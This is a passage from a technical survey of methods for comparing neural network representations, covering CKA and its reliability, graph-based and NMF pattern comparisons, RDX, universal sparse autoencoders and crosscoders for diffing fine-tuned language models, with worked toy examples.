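In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained groups of networks of different widths. Wider networks were more similar to one another, and the correlation between PWCCA distance (1 minus the score) and test accuracy was −0.96. The researchers suggest that this distance, computed from training images, could predict test accuracy without a validation set. But width may explain the correlation, because it changed along with both similarity and accuracy. The method also requires training several copies of each network.

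### Comparing graphs of inputs

Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, replaced the table of dot products with a graph. Their method, sparse subspace clustering, writes each input's activations as a mix of a few other inputs' activations, so A ≈ A C. It minimises

Σ_ij |c_ij| + (τ/2) ‖A − A C‖², with zeros on the diagonal of C

The zeros stop an input from simply copying itself, and the first term favours mixes with few ingredients. For the toy layer, the exact solution with the smallest total is:

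- image 1 = 0.5 × image 4
- image 2 = image 3 − 0.5 × image 4
- image 3 = image 2 + 0.5 × image 4
- image 4 = 2 × image 1

Image 3 also equals image 1 plus image 2, but those weights add up to 2 instead of 1.5. The graph then links each pair of inputs with a weight of |c_ij| + |c_ji|. This weight is 2.5 between images 1 and 4, 2 between images 2 and 3, and 0.5 between image 4 and each of images 2 and 3. To compare two layers, Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis apply the CKA formula to their graphs in place of K and L.

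The toy example shows two side effects. Image 4 appears in three of the four mixes because its activations are large, so a small weight is enough. Image 4 is also linked to image 2, although they contain different patterns, because the absolute value turns a subtraction into a positive link. The method also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation has the same effect on C as raising τ from 10, the value used in the experiments, to 40, but it does not change linear CKA.

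In deeper layers, the links increasingly joined images of the same class. To test how closely the graph follows the network's decisions, the researchers gave each CIFAR-10 test image the class with the greatest total link weight to it in the last convolutional layer:

| Network | Agreement between graph and network | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of graph labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97% | 96.1% | 95.4% |
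| ResNet-34 | 98.3% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.5% | 94.8% | 90.6% |

The graph can also help explain errors. A cat that one network confidently classified as a bird had its strongest links to birds, then airplanes, then cats. High agreement is to be expected this late in a network, where a good classifier has already separated the classes. Under neural collapse, choosing the nearest class average would give the same labels as the network. The paper does not test this baseline, so it does not show that the sparse mixes add anything.

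### Blocks of similar layers

If an analyst compares every layer of a network with every other and colours the scores, groups of similar neighbouring layers appear as bright squares along the diagonal. Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis made such maps for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Test accuracy | Pattern in the map |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 92% | Mostly distinct layers |
| VGG-16 | 94% | Blocks towards the end |
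| VGG-24 | 93% | Similar to VGG-16 |
| VGG-29 | 62% | More prominent blocks |
| ResNet-36, 5% of the data | 56% | Two large blocks in the first half |
| ResNet-36, 50% of the data | 92% | Weaker blocks in the first half |
| ResNet-36, all the data | 94% | Small, local blocks in the first half |
| Wide ResNet-28, after 1 epoch | 35% | One block over the first two-thirds |
| Wide ResNet-28, after 100 epochs | 95% | Smaller blocks |

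They interpret the blocks as excess capacity. On this view, a network that is too large for its data does not need all its layers, so it settles into groups of layers that do much the same thing. They also suggest that the maps could show, without labels, when training has matured.

The results fit this interpretation only partly. The Wide ResNet's largest block appeared after one epoch, although the network's size and training data were the same then as after 100 epochs. Spare capacity therefore cannot explain why the block was larger early in training. A simpler explanation is that many layers had not yet learned to do anything distinctive. ResNet-36 kept the blocks in its second half even when trained on all the data, so blocks are not a sign of poor training either.

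VGG-29 is a doubtful example as well. The researchers call its drop to 62% a symptom of overfitting, but the network may instead have failed to optimise. Training accuracy would distinguish the two, because an overfitted network does well on its training data, but the researchers do not report it. *Deep Residual Learning* (He and colleagues, 2016) describes networks whose accuracy falls as they become deeper, and rules out overfitting as the cause because training error rises too. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer network without skip connections had higher training and test error than a 20-layer one. VGG networks also lack skip connections, and VGG-29 needed 160 epochs where the others needed 100.

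Kornblith and colleagues made a plain convolutional network eight times deeper and found that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. To check more directly whether layers were idle, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers added nothing useful for classification. A similarity map alone cannot establish this. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that high CKA between two layers means that they preserve a similar arrangement of inputs, not that one is a copy of the other.

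### A few images can create a block

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) introduced the term "block structure" for the blocks in linear CKA maps, and found them in networks that were large relative to their training set. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the blocks to a small number of images with very large activations.

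The mechanism follows from another way to write CKA. If λ_i is the variance of A along its i-th principal component and u_i is the list of the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1, and μ_j and v_j are the same for B, then

CKA = Σ_ij λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / √(Σ_i λ_i² × Σ_j μ_j²)

When one component dominates each layer, CKA depends almost entirely on whether those two components agree. A few extreme inputs can create this dominance. Suppose two layers have a single unit each, with activations of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) for four images. These are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. If we add a fifth image that gives an activation of 20 in both layers, CKA rises to 0.99, even though the activations for the other four images are the same.

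In the networks with blocks, Nguyen and colleagues found that most images had small values along the first component, while a few had values orders of magnitude larger. These dominant images had similar backgrounds, which were blue in one ResNet-164 and white in another that differed only in its random seed. Plain blue images produced even larger activations in the first network than the photographs did. When the researchers left out the 10% most dominant images, the blocks disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one network leaving out 1% was enough.

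This weakens the view that the layers in a block do nothing useful. For the other 90% of images, those layers may differ considerably. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. This removed the blocks without reducing accuracy, and accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-100 and when training data was limited. Varying the colours of the training images also reduced the blocks. Blocks appeared only in networks that were large for their data, but the size of a block does not measure how much capacity is wasted.

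It is unclear how far this explanation applies to the graph-based maps. The toy example suggests that images with large activations could be linked to many others and so dominate the graph too. But Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis found that widening a network barely changed the blocks in their maps, whereas the blocks in linear CKA maps had grown with width, so the two kinds of map may show different things. Recomputing the graphs without the dominant images would be a simple test.

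### Scores that move while behaviour stays the same

Dominant images arise naturally, but researchers can also produce the same effect on purpose. Davari and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can change greatly while a network's behaviour hardly changes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes two of their results. In the first, they took two identical sets of activations and moved a single input far away in one copy. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before. In the second, they altered several layers of a network to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, while barely changing the network's behaviour.

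Noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers their CKA.

These results mean that, even without a deliberate attack, a low CKA score does not show that two networks behave differently, and a high score may depend on a few inputs. An analyst can check for that dependence by removing the inputs with the largest activations and recomputing the score. Switching from CKA to SVCCA or PWCCA would not obviously help. The same survey reports that, in a study of BERT and ResNet models, CKA followed differences in behaviour more closely than the CCA measures did.

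### Which measures pass which tests

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 similarity measures on six tests, using 14 network designs and seven data sets of graphs, text and images. Each test starts from networks or layers for which there is some reason to expect a particular order of similarity:

- **Accuracy difference:** networks with similar accuracy should have similar representations.
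- **Output difference:** so should networks that give similar predictions for individual inputs.
- **Random labels, shortcuts and augmentation:** networks trained in the same way should resemble each other more than networks trained with a different share of random labels, a different reliance on planted clues, or different amounts of altered training data.
- **Layer order:** layers close together in a network should be more alike than layers far apart.

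These results are for one language model (BERT on film reviews) and one image classifier (ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes). Higher values are better, and 1 is perfect. The accuracy, output and layer tests use rank correlations. The other tests measure how well the score separates pairs within a group from pairs across groups.

| Test | CKA, text | SVCCA, text | PWCCA, text | CKA, images | SVCCA, images | PWCCA, images |
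|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.33 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Output difference | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

CKA is the most dependable of the three measures here, but it is far from reliable. In BERT, it barely distinguishes networks that learned different shortcuts. None of the three tracks differences in accuracy well, so a similarity score is a poor substitute for testing both networks. PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly but almost completely fails to order ResNet18's, so a measure that works well on one kind of network may fail on another.

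Across all the networks and tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. For images, Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity, a much less common measure. It finds each input's nearest neighbours in each network and computes the share of these neighbours that both networks have in common. A few extreme inputs should affect Jaccard similarity less than they affect CKA, because each input counts equally however large its activations are.

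A measure may also score low because the test itself is flawed. The random-label test is based on the assumption that networks trained on random labels resemble each other, but Morcos and colleagues found that such networks were no closer to each other than to networks trained on correct labels. If that is true of the networks in the benchmark, an accurate measure will score lower on this test. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that networks that behave identically may work differently inside. Except in the layer-order test, they used only the last hidden layer, so the benchmark offers little guidance on comparing the middle layers of different networks.

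## Comparing networks pattern by pattern

An analyst cannot tell from a similarity score which patterns two networks share. Suppose we compare the toy layer A with a second network whose two units have the activations

B = [3 0 3 6; 1 0 1 2]

Both units in B follow the strengths of pattern 1, (1, 0, 1, 2), and neither responds to pattern 2. B therefore gives images 1 and 3 identical activations, although image 3 also contains pattern 2. Yet linear CKA is higher between A and B (0.86) than between A and the layer [2 1 3 4; 1 2 3 2] (0.70), which has both patterns. SVCCA between A and B is 1, the maximum, because B has only one direction to match and A contains it.

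To find the missing pattern, an analyst can factorise each network's activations separately and then match the patterns, or factorise both networks' activations together with a shared F.

### Matching patterns by their strengths

After factorising each network separately, the analyst can compare rows of F instead of columns of O, because both networks receive the same inputs. B needs only one pattern, with strengths (1, 0, 1, 2). These strengths have a correlation of 1 with those of A's pattern 1 and −0.71 with those of A's pattern 2, so A's pattern 2 has no counterpart in B.

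Mahner and colleagues rely on the same principle with their image-similarity tables, since every pattern is a list of strengths over the same images. They calculate each similarity as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two images' activations. This value is never negative, so NMF can be used even when some activations are negative.

Matching patterns one to one can underestimate what networks share. If one factorisation puts a dog's ears and snout into a single pattern and the other separates them, no pair matches well, even if both networks represent the same features. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, therefore predict each pattern from all of the other network's activations:

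1. For each class, extract ten patterns from each network as in CRAFT, from patches of images that the network assigns to the class. Use NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for vision transformers (ViTs).
2. Combine the two sets of patches. Keep the patterns fixed and compute their strengths in every patch.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the strengths of one network's pattern from the other network's activations. A penalty on the weights (the lasso) limits how many units it uses.
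4. Measure the correlation between predicted and actual strengths on new images.

The comparison runs in both directions, which matters in the toy example. A predicts B's only pattern perfectly. In the other direction, the best unpenalised linear prediction of pattern 2 from B is (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), while the true strengths are (0, 1, 1, 0). The correlation is 0.71, although B does not respond to pattern 2 at all. The prediction is partly right because pattern 2 tends to appear in images where pattern 1 is weak. A medium score can therefore come from the choice of images, and does not show that a network has learned something like the pattern.

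In one example, ResNet-50 had a pattern for volleyball players in action, especially their hands and arms near the net. The linear model predicted this pattern by combining ResNet-18 units that responded to nets, balls high in the air and athletes' lower bodies.

### Which differences affect decisions

A pattern found in only one network may have little effect on that network's output. Kondapaneni and colleagues estimate each pattern's importance with integrated gradients. They raise the pattern strengths from zero to their actual values in 30 steps. For each pattern, they average the slope of the class score with respect to its strength over these steps, then multiply that average by the pattern's actual strength.

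They also directly test the effect of a poor match. In the replacement test, they take one pattern in network 1, replace its strengths with those predicted from network 2, rebuild the activations and run the final layer. They compare the output with the one they get by predicting the strengths from network 1's own activations. This comparison separates the difference between networks from the error that any linear prediction would make. Worse predictions changed the output more for important patterns but barely changed it for unimportant ones.

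The main experiments compared the next-to-last layers of four pairs of networks: ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, ResNet-50 with a small ViT, the small ViT with a large one, and two ViTs pretrained with different self-supervised methods (DINO and MAE) and then fine-tuned on bird photographs. Most patterns had a similarity above 0.6. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute most of the difference in behaviour between networks to patterns of medium similarity and medium importance, but some important patterns had low similarity.

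ResNet-50 had a pattern for hands lifting a barbell that the small ViT could not reproduce. Predicting it from the small ViT gave values that were too high for weight plates and too low for people. The small ViT had a pattern for mixed fruit, including strawberries, that ResNet-50 could not reproduce. Neither gap makes a network worse. Even without the barbell pattern, the small ViT was slightly more accurate on ImageNet, at 81.3% compared with 79.8% for ResNet-50.

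The researchers checked the method on a difference they had created. They added a small pink square to bird photographs and trained two ResNet-18s. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of common eiders, a species of duck, so it helped identify them. For the second, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it didn't help identify any of them. The first network developed a pattern for the square, which had a similarity of about 0 to every pattern in the second network. Two other eider patterns, for the bird's black and white plumage and for water, still had good matches in the second network.

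Without a planted difference, the number of unmatched patterns depends partly on the settings. Raising the number of patterns per class from 10 to 20 increased the number of dissimilar ones disproportionately, and a stronger lasso penalty lowered the similarity scores. The ten patterns reconstructed some networks much better than others, which may also affect the scores.

### Starting from the disagreements

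Two networks can have nearly the same patterns and still differ in important ways. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, trained a small network on the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8. They compared the network after one epoch (94% accuracy) with the same network after five (98%). NMF with three patterns gave almost identical sets of example images for both. The differences were in digits that the earlier network was unsure about, where the pattern strengths were weaker and noisier. These digits never appear if the analyst displays only the images where a pattern is strongest.

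Their alternative, RDX, does not factorise activations. For each image, it ranks all the others by distance in each network, so D_ij = 1 means that image j is the nearest neighbour of image i. It then calculates

G_ij = tanh(γ (D_ij in network 1 − D_ij in network 2) / the smaller of the two)

where γ controls how quickly the function levels off. If two images have ranks of 1 and 101 in the two networks, the fraction is −100. With ranks of 500 and 600, it is only −0.2, because neither network treats the images as similar. RDX groups images with strongly negative values and shows the groups to the analyst. On the digits, it found unusual 3s, 5s and 8s that the earlier network placed close together and the later one kept apart. In the toy example, such a group would contain images 1 and 3, which are identical in B but not in A.

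RDX also recovered several differences that the researchers had planted, such as whether a network had learned to treat upside-down digits as separate classes. The researchers score a group of images by how many of its pairs are closer together in one network than in the other. RDX beat NMF and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on this score, but the score favours RDX, which selects images by almost the same criterion, so the example images are better evidence. RDX stores a distance for every pair of images, and the researchers tried it on only about 5,000 images. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) uses RDX's calculation to choose training examples when a small network learns from a larger one.

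### One F for both networks

A shared F makes matching unnecessary. If we stack A on top of B and factorise the result with k = 2, we get

O_A = [2 0; 1 1; 0 3], O_B = [3 0; 1 0], F = [1 0 1 2; 0 1 1 0]

The second column of O_B is zero, so network B lacks pattern 2. This comparison uses the joint factorisation described earlier, applied to two networks instead of to one network's layers.

The zero is meaningful only if k is not too large. With k = 3, another exact solution has one copy of pattern 1 for A and a second copy for B, and the two copies have identical rows of F. Pattern 1 then looks like two patterns, each unique to one network, although both networks respond to it in the same images. An analyst can detect this by looking for nearly identical rows of F.

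In large networks, researchers usually replace NMF with a trained encoder. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 patterns for three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet. Each model has its own encoder and its own O. At every training step, the method picks a model at random, computes F from that model's activations alone, and uses it to reconstruct all three:

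loss = Σ_j ‖A_j − O_j F‖

To see which models use a pattern, the researchers count how often it is active when they compute F from each one. If p_i is model i's share of the total and M is the number of models, they calculate

firing entropy = −(1/log M) Σ_i p_i log p_i

A pattern scores 1 if it is active equally often in all the models and 0 if it is active in only one. With three models, a pattern that is active equally often in two and never in the third scores log 2/log 3, or 0.63. The measured scores peaked at 1, with over 1,000 patterns, and at about 0.6, and few were near 0.

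Models can activate a pattern equally often but for different things. For example, the entropy is still 1 if one model activates it only for cats and another only for cars. The researchers therefore also measured how often a pattern was active in all three models for the same part of an image. For the first hundred or so patterns, ranked by their contribution to reconstruction, 50–80% of activations coincided in this way. Over the top thousand, the average was 27% for DINOv2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the ViT.

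The number of times a pattern was active in all three models had a correlation of 0.63 with its contribution to reconstruction, and 0.89 among patterns with more than 1,000 of these joint activations. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important patterns are also the most universal. However, part of the correlation results from how they calculate the contribution. They use a pattern's average strength, and common patterns have both a higher average and more joint activations.

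The patterns used only by DINOv2 included converging perspective lines, tilted views and the corners of box-like objects. This is plausible, because DINOv2 learns by comparing different crops of the same image. But training favours patterns that all the models share, because F has to reconstruct every model's activations, whichever model it comes from. The small number of unique patterns therefore probably understates the differences between the models.

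Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on each model. Between 23% and 38% of the universal patterns matched a pattern in the ordinary SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5, while practically no random vectors did. They take the low overlap as a sign that universal training finds patterns that separate training misses. A second ordinary SAE with a different seed would be a better baseline than random vectors, because even two ordinary SAEs on DINOv2 can differ considerably.

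### Crosscoders and false differences

Crosscoders, which appeared earlier as a way to share F between layers, can also share it between models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic, compared the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. The encoder reads both models at once, and the loss is the squared error for both plus a penalty

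Σ_j f_j (‖o_j in model 1‖ + ‖o_j in model 2‖)

for each input, where f_j is the strength of pattern j and ‖o_j‖ is the length of its column. If the column is almost zero in one model, the pattern appears to belong only to the other. Out of a million patterns, between four and five thousand appeared to be unique to each model, and almost all the shared ones pointed in similar directions in both.

Lindsey and colleagues also applied NMF to the crosscoder's results. They trained another crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, recorded the length of every pattern's column in all 30 layers, and factorised the resulting table with k = 4. One component covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the later layers. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. This suggests that the larger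 models represent something new in their middle layers.

Most patterns unique to the original or fine-tuned Claude model were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues likewise report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that patterns exclusive to one model tend to be active more often and to mix several meanings. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many patterns that seem exclusive to one model are present in both. They identified two ways the sparsity penalty creates false differences.

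The first, complete shrinkage, happens when a pattern is weak in one model. Suppose B has a third unit with activations of (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0), so it responds weakly to pattern 2. With F as above, representing this response would remove a squared error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 but add 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 to the penalty. The loss is therefore lower when the crosscoder leaves the column at zero, which makes pattern 2 look unique to A.

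In the other case, latent decoupling, other patterns represent the shared one. Pattern 1 has a column of length 2.24 in A and 3.16 in B, and its strengths add up to 4. The penalty for one shared pattern is 4 × (2.24 + 3.16) = 21.6. The penalty for two separate patterns is the same, 4 × 2.24 + 4 × 3.16, so it doesn't favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found real pairs of this kind, with one pattern for each model and both pointing in exactly the same direction.

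To check a pattern that seems unique to the fine-tuned model, researchers find the multiple β of the pattern's contribution that best fits each model's activations, then divide the original model's β by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means that the pattern is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. Applying the test to the original model's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and applying it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling. The check assumes that a direction means the same thing in both models, which is reasonable after fine-tuning but not for unrelated networks.

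The researchers trained crosscoders on the small language model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With the penalty, 3,176 patterns appeared to be unique to the chat model, but most failed the check. They propose using a BatchTopK crosscoder instead, which has no penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch. Shrinking a column then has no benefit, and splitting a shared pattern uses two of those activations instead of one. Most of the patterns this crosscoder identified as unique to the chat model passed the check.

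They also tested whether these patterns affect the output, by adding the patterns' contributions to the original model's activations and running the remaining layers of the chat model. From each crosscoder, they used the 3,176 patterns that looked most specific to the chat model. With BatchTopK, the more specific half of these closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over nine tokens near the start of a reply, while the less specific half closed only 6%. With the penalty, ranking patterns by column length did not identify the more useful half.

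The comparison is still incomplete after the repair. Over full replies, what the crosscoders failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as their patterns did. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new pattern from an old one that the chat model uses in different situations.

### Before and after further training

Fine-tuning for a narrow purpose may change only a few patterns, so a crosscoder can reconstruct both models well without finding them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared crosscoders on ten models with known changes, such as one trained on a word-guessing game. A crosscoder succeeded on a model if the examples and a steering test both confirmed that a pattern it found was relevant. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five models, depending on how many active patterns they allowed. The Delta-Crosscoder method, which reserves some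 patterns for the difference between the two models' activations, succeeded on all ten.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) similarly divides the dictionary in advance into patterns for model 1, patterns for model 2 and shared patterns. In the toy example, this means fixing some columns of O_B at zero before training. The method makes unique patterns easier to find and works for models with different designs. But the analyst has to choose how many unique patterns to allow. A shared pattern could also still end up in a place reserved for one model's patterns, so the result needs the same kind of check.

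A crosscoder can cover more than two models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses one to compare a teacher model with its student before and after distillation, the training in which the student learns from the teacher. The patterns explained 75.5% of the variance in the original student's activations and 76.0% in the distilled student's. Comparing the fit is useful because a difference in fit could be mistaken for a difference in patterns. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) applies a crosscoder to versions of a model trained on successive tasks to track how each pattern's direction changes as the model forgets earlier tasks.

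The choice of inputs also limits what a comparison can find. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trains its crosscoders on a mixture of reasoning traces and general text, 200 million tokens of each, so that the patterns cover both. If the inputs contained no mathematics, a difference in how two models handle equations would not appear in F.

### Do pattern differences reflect training quality?

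The digit experiment comes closest to linking specific differences to better training. It compares two stages of one run, so the design, data and starting weights are the same. But it covers only that run, and two equally accurate networks would also disagree about some digits. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that they need to do more to connect the differences to performance. In a comparison of models on maple trees, only some of the differences RDX found matched differences in classification.

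To judge any such difference, we need to know how much networks of the same design vary when only the random seed changes. In a study of visual concepts, Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned DINO twice with different seeds, and the two versions had an average similarity of 0.89. Each version had an average similarity of 0.80 to MAE, which was about as accurate. Pretraining therefore had an effect beyond that of the seed. However, both DINO versions started from the same pretrained weights, so the baseline covers only the randomness of fine-tuning.

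They also trained several ResNet-18s on bird photographs from scratch. Two networks that differed only in their seed had very similar patterns. They trained a third without the 169 waterbird classes, then refitted only its final classifier to all the species. Its accuracy was 25%, compared with 34% for the ordinary network, but its patterns differed from the ordinary network's only slightly more than the patterns of the two seeds differed from each other. Adding photographs of cars to the training data changed the patterns much more, and pretraining on ImageNet changed them most.

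In the pink-square experiment, by contrast, the two networks had clearly different patterns but almost the same accuracy, about 34%. Differences in patterns seem to depend more on what a network was trained on than on how well it performs. One possible reason is that a network trained without waterbirds still learns about wings, beaks and plumage from other birds, and loses only the finer distinctions. With ten patterns per class, those distinctions may be too small to get their own patterns.

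Most of these conditions had only one network, so the results are suggestive at best. A proper test would keep the design and the classes fixed, train several networks with different seeds at each of several levels of quality, and compare every pair. The patterns would be informative about quality if they differed more between networks from different levels than between networks from the same level. The replacement test could then show whether the patterns missing from the worse networks account for their extra errors.
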